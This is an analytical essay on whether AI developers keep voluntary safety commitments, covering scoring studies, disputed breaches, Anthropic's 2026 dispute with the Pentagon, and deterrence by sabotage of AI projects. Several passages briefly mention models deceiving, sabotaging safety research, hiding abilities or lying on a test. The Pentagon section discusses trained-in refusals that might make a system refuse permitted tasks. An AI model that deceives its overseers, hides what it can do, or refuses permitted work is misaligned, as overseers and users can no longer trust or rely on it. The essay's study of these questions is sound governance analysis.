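In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for instance, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming"), to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point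 for each indicator that it showed it met in material it had published by the end of 2024. Press reports and leaks did not count.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 per cent in their abstract but 53.3 per cent in the body of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent.

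Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, because its table gives Palantir full marks while its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero. With only 16 companies, changing one company's score from zero to full marks raises the average by about six percentage points.

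The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection's result fits that explanation. It signed in July but scored 37 per cent, below the average for the later signatories. The other six July signatories, which all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, by the time of the scoring, averaged 74 per cent. Being a large model developer therefore seems to matter more than signing early.

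### What a point means

A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose how scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that full openness about security measures could weaken them. A company could earn points for doing very little. All 16 companies got credit for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

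Some companies earned points without doing anything. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and received full marks. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. Some companies also lost points for failing to protect model weights even though they hardly developed models.

The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed in 76 per cent of cases before discussing the rest. They would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time if each had awarded points at random to about half the indicators, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They disagreed mainly because the commitments were vague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns of the same problem with safety frameworks and suggests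 that companies turn broad commitments into specific controls before a reviewer checks them.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories it names. The publication rate was therefore 60 per cent. It was lower at the original deadline in February 2025, when The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the first 16 signatories had not fully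 met the promise.

A developer can publish a safety framework that still leaves it free to do almost anything. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and often did not specify who would decide.

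These low scores measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. AI companies have also had much less time than airlines to develop such rules. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company could reach 54 per cent by combining the best practices its competitors had already adopted, so inexperience explains only part of the gap.

The counts are even less useful for predicting whether a signatory would abandon a dangerous model. Publishing takes a few months of staff time, while abandoning a model could cost billions of dollars, so planners can learn almost nothing about that decision from the 60 per cent.

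### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades measure safety, so a company can get a low one without breaking its word. DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments. But the institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. All four had signed at Seoul, so the best-graded companies were retreating from the most demanding part of what they had promised there.

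Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The other four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, took the bottom four places, and not answering may have lowered their grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and let customers choose the safety controls. These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding that companies weakened their pledges, which anyone can confirm by comparing the old and new policies.

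### Disputed breaches

The Midas Project keeps a public record of changes to companies' safety policies and of apparent breaches. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the project's main findings, including that Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

The clearest case is xAI, which in August 2025 adopted a framework that ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. That may be a real improvement, but a score just under the limit deserves some suspicion when the developer runs the test itself.

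The case against Google is weaker. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where the underlying Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1. Google first told The Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then said it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already using it. If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise without showing that it had.

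The Midas Project's record helps identify specific failures, but it cannot show how often companies keep their promises. A watchdog that looks for breaches will find more of them at companies that make many precise promises, and it has no reason to list every promise that a company kept.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex claim

The Midas Project's most serious claim is that OpenAI appears to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If so, releasing the model without them would also have been illegal,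 because SB 53 had just made companies' own frameworks binding in California.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones.

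The wording seems to favour The Midas Project. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, also thought the text was clear. (Encode's president was one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, so OpenAI's critics are not entirely independent of one another.) OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.3-Codex*, released with the model, describes some results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Improvement does not prove that the model had reached the level OpenAI had in mind, but it makes the company's reliance on indirect tests harder to defend.

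OpenAI therefore probably broke its framework as most readers would have understood it, but nobody outside the company could show that the model needed the missing safeguards. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied these safeguards to models it used internally.

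OpenAI explained what it meant by its rule in the same report that announced the model. For anyone relying on an ambiguous limit, it is safer to assume that the developer will choose the reading that lets it release its product.

### Do companies keep the promises that suit them?

One explanation for the mixed record is that companies keep promises that cost little money or are good for business and neglect the others. The indicators Wang and colleagues used allow a rough test of this explanation. The middle two columns of this table are estimates.

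| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Benefit to the business | Companies with credit, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Low | High | 16 |
| Join a forum on AI safety | Low | Some | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | Low | Some | 15 |
| Publish safety evaluations | Medium | Some | 5 |
| Red-team for every named risk | High | Low | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | Medium | Low | 2 |
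| Detect insider threats | High | High | 1 or 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Low | Low | 0 |

The top of the table fits the explanation well. Every company reported what its models can do, which is also advertising. Helping citizens understand AI is fairly inexpensive but does little to increase sales, and no company got credit for it. This suggests the benefit to the business matters at least as much as the cost.

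Insider threats don't fit this explanation, because a model's weights are among a developer's most valuable property and it has a strong reason to guard them against theft by its own staff. Companies probably do more about this than they publish. But the same could be true of red-teaming and sharing information with governments, so secrecy may account for part of the pattern that seemed to support the explanation.

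Companies did well at labelling AI-generated images, even though labelling costs money and brings in few customers. Six of the eight companies with relevant models sat on the committee of a group that sets a common labelling standard. A shared standard makes a promise cheaper to keep, and a company that follows it loses little to competitors who do the same.

Outsiders can see more clearly how companies treat limits that might seriously hurt their business. Four developers weakened their pledges to pause, Google gave up its pledge on weapons, and OpenAI reportedly never provided the computing capacity it had promised its safety team. But Anthropic put stricter safeguards in place in 2025 before it was sure they were necessary, and it delayed its next model in 2026. In the known cases where companies made sacrifices to keep a promise, they gave up weeks or a modest share of their resources,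 and no developer has yet given up its market position.

### Does a record predict conduct?

Political scientists disagree about how much a state's past behaviour affects whether others believe it. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. An ally that backs down therefore gets a reputation for weakness, but an adversary doesn't, because its opponents think it had no choice. If this applies to AI, a developer that breaks a promise will quickly seem untrustworthy, but one that pauses will earn little trust from its rivals, who will assume that its model wasn't ready.

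Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the other side's power and interests at the time. From 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass. Press found that American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously because they paid more attention to growing Soviet power than to the missed deadlines.

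Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), which used data on military disputes. They found that states that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges than states that had stood firm. They also pointed out that studies of individual crises underestimate the effect of reputation, because a reputation for firmness prevents many crises from starting. Their evidence is a correlation, and states that back down may also be weaker in ways the data don't measure.

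All three studies are about what audiences believe, mostly about threats, whereas a planner wants to know what a developer will do. Their findings can still be combined. Press is right that present incentives come first, which is also the point of Selten's test. But outsiders cannot see all of a developer's incentives, such as how much its leaders would mind breaking their word. A developer's record helps fill that gap if it includes occasions when the developer would have gained by breaking a promise.

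Suppose a planner gives a developer a 0.4 chance of being sincere. If 99 per cent of sincere developers and 95 per cent of insincere ones would keep a promise that is easy to keep, seeing the developer keep it raises that chance only to 0.41, and seeing ten such promises kept in a row raises it only to 0.5. If 80 per cent of sincere developers and 20 per cent of insincere ones would keep a promise that is hard to keep, seeing the developer keep it raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.73.

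The AI records fit this reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three highest scores for the period through 2024, and they also led the Future of Life Institute's index in 2026. Their record was therefore a fairly good predictor of which companies would continue to disclose the most, but not of whether they would keep expensive limits, since all three weakened their pledges to pause. Lower in the index, even the ranking was unstable, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh between the winter and summer editions.

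### From a record to a probability

If every promise had a 0.52 chance of being kept, a planner with a reliance threshold of 0.5 could rely on all of them, and the software company, with its threshold of 0.75, could rely on none. Relying on all or none of them makes no sense, because the 52 per cent is an average over very different companies and promises. It also measures published evidence that promises were kept, which may differ from how often they were kept.

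Let k be the share of promises that companies really kept. Let a be the chance that a kept promise earns a point, and b the chance that a broken one does. The average score is then

ka + (1 − k)b.

If 70 per cent of kept promises and 10 per cent of broken ones earned credit, a score of 52 per cent would mean that companies kept 70 per cent of their promises. If those rates were 90 and 30 per cent, the same score would mean that they kept only 37 per cent. The uncertainty is greater for the security of model weights. If only one in five companies that protected their weights had published enough to earn credit, and no others earned any, a score of 17 per cent would mean that 85 per cent had kept their word.

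A planner should start from the promises that most resemble the one in question. Suppose a developer seems to have kept 48 of 50 promises. Of these, 38 were easy to keep, and it kept them all. The other 12 were hard to keep, and it seems to have kept ten. Laplace's rule, a simple way to turn a short record into a probability, adds one kept and one broken promise to the count and then takes the share kept. Without this adjustment, a developer that had kept both of its two promises would appear certain to keep a third.

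| Adjustment | Record or assumption | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 50 kept | 0.94 |
| Cost | 10 of the 12 expensive promises apparently kept | 0.79 |
| Visibility | Outsiders notice two in three breaches, so 9 of 12 probably kept | 0.71 |
| Leadership | 20 per cent chance of a new leader, who would keep the promise with probability 0.5 | 0.67 |

The software company would have relied on this developer based on the full record, or even on the expensive promises alone. After all three adjustments, it should pay for a second supplier, but a planner with a threshold of 0.5 could still rely on the developer.

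A developer that kept its promises when outsiders could check may behave differently when nobody can. Its record on visible promises is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep a less visible one, such as a limit on the internal use of a model. A planner should treat such a promise as less likely to be kept than the record suggests.

How much a change of leadership weakens a promise depends on who really made it. Inflection signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight months later Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. Inflection's name and commitments remained, but most of the people who had made the commitments were gone. A change of leader matters less when a promise is in a contract or when many employees would resist breaking it.

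These adjustments help little if the temptation to break a promise is far greater than any in the record. No developer has had to choose between keeping a promise and gaining a decisive lead over all its rivals, so a planner has to judge that case almost entirely from the developer's incentives. Incentives can also make a developer more reliable than its record suggests. A developer that would owe heavy damages for withdrawing a model will probably keep it running, even if it has broken half of its earlier promises.

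## Why real limits are dismissed as bluff

A planner who has learned to discount promises can go too far and dismiss a real limit as a bluff. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on the military use of its models, and threatened penalties that could cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic kept the limits and sued the government within two weeks. If officials thought the company was bluffing, they made a serious but fairly understandable mistake.

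### How distrust gets counted twice

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. He didn't think this was always irrational, because ambiguous behaviour is hard to interpret without some prior belief. People go wrong when they treat behaviour as confirming their belief even though it fits the opposite belief equally well. Ole Holsti had found this habit in John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. Dulles attributed friendly Soviet moves to weakness, so he could hardly have learned of Soviet goodwill if there had been any.

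Suppose 80 per cent of sincere developers and 20 per cent of insincere ones would make a certain sacrifice. An observer who starts with a 0.5 chance that a developer is sincere should raise that to 0.8 after seeing it make the sacrifice, while one who starts at 0.1 should raise it only to 0.31. Both have reasoned correctly. But the second observer may also decide that companies do everything for publicity, so 70 per cent of insincere developers would make the sacrifice too, and the estimate then rises only from 0.1 to 0.11. This observer has counted the same distrust twice, once in the starting estimate and again in interpreting the evidence.

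People who suspect that restraint is marketing are often partly right. Amodei himself says that responsible practices attract recruits, and critics call his support for regulation a way to shut out competitors. But a company can profit from a limit and still intend to keep it, so it is more useful to ask whether the company would keep the limit if the good publicity stopped.

A broken promise can also make people doubt promises that have little to do with it. If a developer has a 0.4 chance of being sincere, and 20 per cent of sincere developers and 80 per cent of insincere ones would break a certain promise, then breaking it lowers the chance that the developer is sincere to 0.14. It is reasonable to apply that lower estimate to other promises that depend on the same motives. But a developer that gives up a pledge to pause because its rivals won't pause may still refuse to sell to a customer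 it distrusts.

People tend to assume that a limit is negotiable when it blocks something they want. They have some reason to, because negotiators often say "never" when they would accept a better offer.

### Why good intentions are hard to prove

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares two things a state may want a rival to believe. In coercive bargaining, the state wants the rival to think it cares enough about a disputed asset to fight for it, so the state has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants and how badly. In reassurance, the state wants the rival to think their goals are compatible, so it has a reason to hide any conflict. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder, though not impossible.

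Reassurance is difficult partly because it can be dangerous for an honest state. A state that is willing to fight risks little by saying so, while a bluffer risks having to fight or back down. But a peaceful state usually has to give up some of its protection to show that it is peaceful, and it will suffer if it has misjudged its rival. Some peaceful states therefore don't take that risk, and a rival can't easily tell them from hostile ones. The power shift makes this worse, because a state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to seem harmless until it does.

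The rival may also misjudge which issue motivates a state's behaviour. If a state gives way in a dispute, it may share the rival's aims, or it may not care much about that dispute. This is less of a problem in bargaining, because each side wants the other to know its priorities and make concessions on them. But a hostile state that wants to seem friendly would rather disguise its priorities, for instance by presenting an aggressive act as a response to a minor local problem.

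A developer with a firm limit often has to convince a customer both that it won't give way on the limit and that it will accommodate the customer on everything else. The firmer it is about the limit, the more the customer may wonder what else it will refuse.

### Anthropic's two limits

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. While these limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement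 worth up to $200 million over two years.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

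| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he will label it a "supply chain risk", or may use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| 27 February | At 3:47 p.m. President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the department to phase it out. Hegseth then bars military contractors from any business with the company |
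| 3–4 March | The department formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California suspends the measures |
| 27 August | Lin rules against the government on most claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused a law meant for saboteurs. The appeals court applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this Act covers interference by "any person", while the law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says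 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but thought the law applied to the company's actions regardless of its motives.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while the rest of the government may use Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed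 rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

The courts also disagreed about how firmly Anthropic could enforce the limits. Lin found that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or change a model once it was in place. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority in Washington as finding Anthropic "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, which might make a defence system "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

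A limit trained into a model is more believable than a contract clause because the developer doesn't have to catch violations to enforce it. But it also gives customers more to fear, since the model might refuse to do something they thought they had paid for. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement by a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. The worry is reasonable, but it is a much better reason to choose another supplier than to forbid contractors to use Claude in unrelated work.

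### What each side could have known

The department had good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. The company had kept the same two limits for two years and gave similar reasons for them in private and in public. It also offered to help with a handover, and a company desperate to keep a contract doesn't usually make it easier for the customer to leave. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reached in the first half of 2026, so losing it was unlikely to change Amodei's mind.

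There was also evidence that Anthropic might give way. It had already given up most of its restrictions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, later said in a court declaration that the company had offered in December to consider exceptions if officials called to ask. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons a year earlier. The new version of Anthropic's safety policy, without the promise to pause, took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. An official who noticed all this might well have expected one more concession. But the evidence that the limits were real was stronger, because Anthropic's concessions had consistently stopped at the same two uses.

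The department may not have thought Anthropic was bluffing. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, which it could do whether or not Anthropic gave way. Trump announced the ban 73 minutes before the deadline. Hegseth called Anthropic's position "corporate virtue-signaling", which suggests he thought the limits were marketing, but he might have been just as angry if he had believed they were sincere.

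Anthropic also had to judge whether the government was bluffing. There were reasons to think so. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it, and it could hardly be both. The law he invoked gave him no power to stop contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Michael kept exchanging drafts with Amodei, and wrote "I think we are very close here" the morning after the department signed its designation. But Hegseth had already committed himself in writing to the same term for every supplier, so an exception for Anthropic would have embarrassed him. He carried out the threat, including the parts that Lin later found illegal, so the limits of his legal authority were poor evidence that he was bluffing.

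Yoder cites Schelling's point that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" works only with an assurance that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. The department's assurance was poor. Its lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. If Anthropic suspected in February that accepting would not save it, it had less reason to give in.

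### Did the refusal make Anthropic's other limits more believable?

Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Lin's injunction limited the damage a month later, but Anthropic couldn't count on that when it refused.

Suppose a planner thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic was sincere about its limits in general. If 70 per cent of sincere companies and 15 per cent of insincere ones would refuse under such a threat, Anthropic's refusal raises that chance to about 76 per cent. An increase of about this size seems fair for similar limits on what customers may do with its models, such as a ban on developing biological weapons.

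The refusal is weaker evidence about a promise to slow down. It put sales at risk, but Anthropic could still train its next model as fast as before. If the planner sees only an even chance that the same motives lie behind both kinds of limit, the estimate for a promise to slow down should rise from 0.4 to about 0.58, still below the software company's threshold of 0.75. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause that same week, which would lower the estimate again.

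A company may keep its limit and still do little to prevent what the limit forbids, because a competitor may take the work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". Someone worried about autonomous weapons could therefore be no safer even if they were right to believe Anthropic.

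### Would rivals sabotage a bid for AI dominance?

Governments face a similar question about one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, claims that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The paper claims that the major powers are already in this position. If that is right, an American government that dismissed the danger of sabotage could start a war.

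The trigger is unclear because a bid for dominance could grow out of ordinary commercial research, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A particular worry is AI systems that improve AI with little human involvement. That is a somewhat better line to watch, but it is still hard to tell when it has been crossed. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not say for certain whether AI progress had passed the company's threshold. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information.

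Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could see large data centres but could not reliably tell what the chips inside were doing. A state could miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or attack because of one that never happened. A state can wait until after a nuclear attack to retaliate, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, so it must act on a guess. Supporters of deterrence can reply that it has never required perfect information, and that AI developers guard their secrets badly enough for spies to learn a lot.

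Whether a rival would carry out the threat depends on the kind of sabotage. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that being overpowered would be five times as bad for the rival as a war. Bombing the data centres would start a war and stop the project with probability 0.8, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being overpowered exceeds 1/(0.8 × 5), or 0.25. A secret cyberattack might be only a twentieth as bad for the rival as a war and succeed with probability 0.2, so it is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 0.05/(0.2 × 5), or 0.05. A rival that puts the risk at 0.245, the figure in the earlier example, would hack but not bomb. The threat to hack is therefore believable, but it deters the leader less than a believable threat to bomb would, because the leader would still have an 80 per cent chance of finishing after a cyberattack.

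The nuclear record fits this fairly well. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and delayed the country's nuclear programme without ending it. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test and decided against it, although China could hardly have struck back at the United States. But states have sometimes gone further. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

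Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND (2025) doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states make the arrangement more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals inspect them. These measures would help, but the need for them shows that much of the deterrent has yet to be built.

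In a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claimed that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use" superintelligent AI against them. Patell and Guest object that states could build trust deliberately. The sabotage threat itself depends on some trust, because a country gains nothing by holding back if it expects its data centres to be attacked anyway.

An American planner shouldn't ignore the threat of a Chinese attack just because it is doubtful. If racing ahead would gain the country 1 unit of value and provoking a serious attack would lose it 20 units, the planner needs to be about 95 per cent sure that no such attack would follow, and what is known about Chinese intentions doesn't justify that much confidence.

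### Companies as seen from abroad

A foreign government may treat an American company's promises as part of American policy. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. This evidence covers only one system and one group of researchers, but their conclusion has some basis. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

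Anthropic's dispute with the department probably confirmed this view. An official in Beijing could see that an American company had refused its own government at great risk, and that American judges had partly protected it. The official could also see that the government had threatened to compel the company and had other suppliers ready. The government needs only one developer to agree. If five American developers each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular military use, the chance that all five refused would be only 33 per cent. So a company's pledge does little to reassure a foreign government, even when the company is sincere.

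### Making a real limit believable

A developer can separate its real limits from its bargaining positions before it starts to negotiate. Anthropic began with a longer list of restrictions and gave most of them up, so it seemed likely to give up the last two as well. A short list that stayed the same throughout would have been easier to believe. A developer that drops one promise should explain which others still stand and why the reason for dropping the first doesn't apply to them.

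It can also make clear what the limit does not cover. Michael feared that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations, and an offer to consider exceptions by telephone is unlikely to have eased that fear. A written list of permitted uses, together with tests run by the customer, would have been more reassuring. If a model carried out 200 randomly chosen permitted tasks without refusing any, the customer could be about 95 per cent sure that it would refuse fewer than 1.5 per cent of such tasks. These tests would do much to ease the fear of an accidental refusal, though they wouldn't rule out one that someone had deliberately hidden.

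Whether to state a limit publicly is a harder choice, because a public statement makes it difficult for the developer to back down but also makes the limit humiliating for the other side to accept. By Lin's account, the private talks stayed respectful, and officials first raised the supply chain designation after the dispute had reached the press. A developer would probably do best to publish its limits long before anyone challenges them, and then negotiate in private.

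The audience can ask who has the power to change a limit, how much notice they must give, and whether the company has ever lost anything by keeping to it. It can also offer something modest in return for an exception. A company that is bluffing will often accept, and making an offer risks much less than issuing an ultimatum. If an ultimatum gains 2 when the other side gives way and loses 6 when it doesn't, the audience should be at least 75 per cent sure of a bluff before issuing one. The department didn't need to take that risk, because it was free to hire another supplier and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

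A foreign government should ask Washington rather than the companies. For autonomous weapons, it would need a commitment that covers every American supplier and a way to check that the armed forces are keeping it.
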